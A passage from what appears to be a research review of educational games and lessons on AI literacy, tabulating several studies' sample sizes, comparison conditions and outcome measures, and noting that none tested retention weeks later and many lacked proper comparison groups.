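| LLMimic | 274 adults | Video on the history of AI | Self-rated literacy and response to persuasion | — |
| Google's explorables | 605 adults | Static text, or no lesson | Questions about new cases | — |
| ImaginAItion | 30 adults | — | Graded written answers | — |
| Gamified lesson by Pinski and colleagues | 101 people | Text-based lesson | AI literacy and knowledge of one's own literacy | — |
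| TreasureIsland | Secondary-school students | Ebook with playful resources | Knowledge, skills and attitudes | — |
| AI Odyssey | 9 family members | — | Ten multiple-choice questions | — |

The last column is completely empty. None of these results can show whether players remembered anything a few weeks later.

Half of the rows have no comparison group, and the comparison groups for Jumpy and LLMimic studied something else.

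Making With Code's evaluation of retro-gamer would fill one of the empty cells, since its students take their last test after a week.
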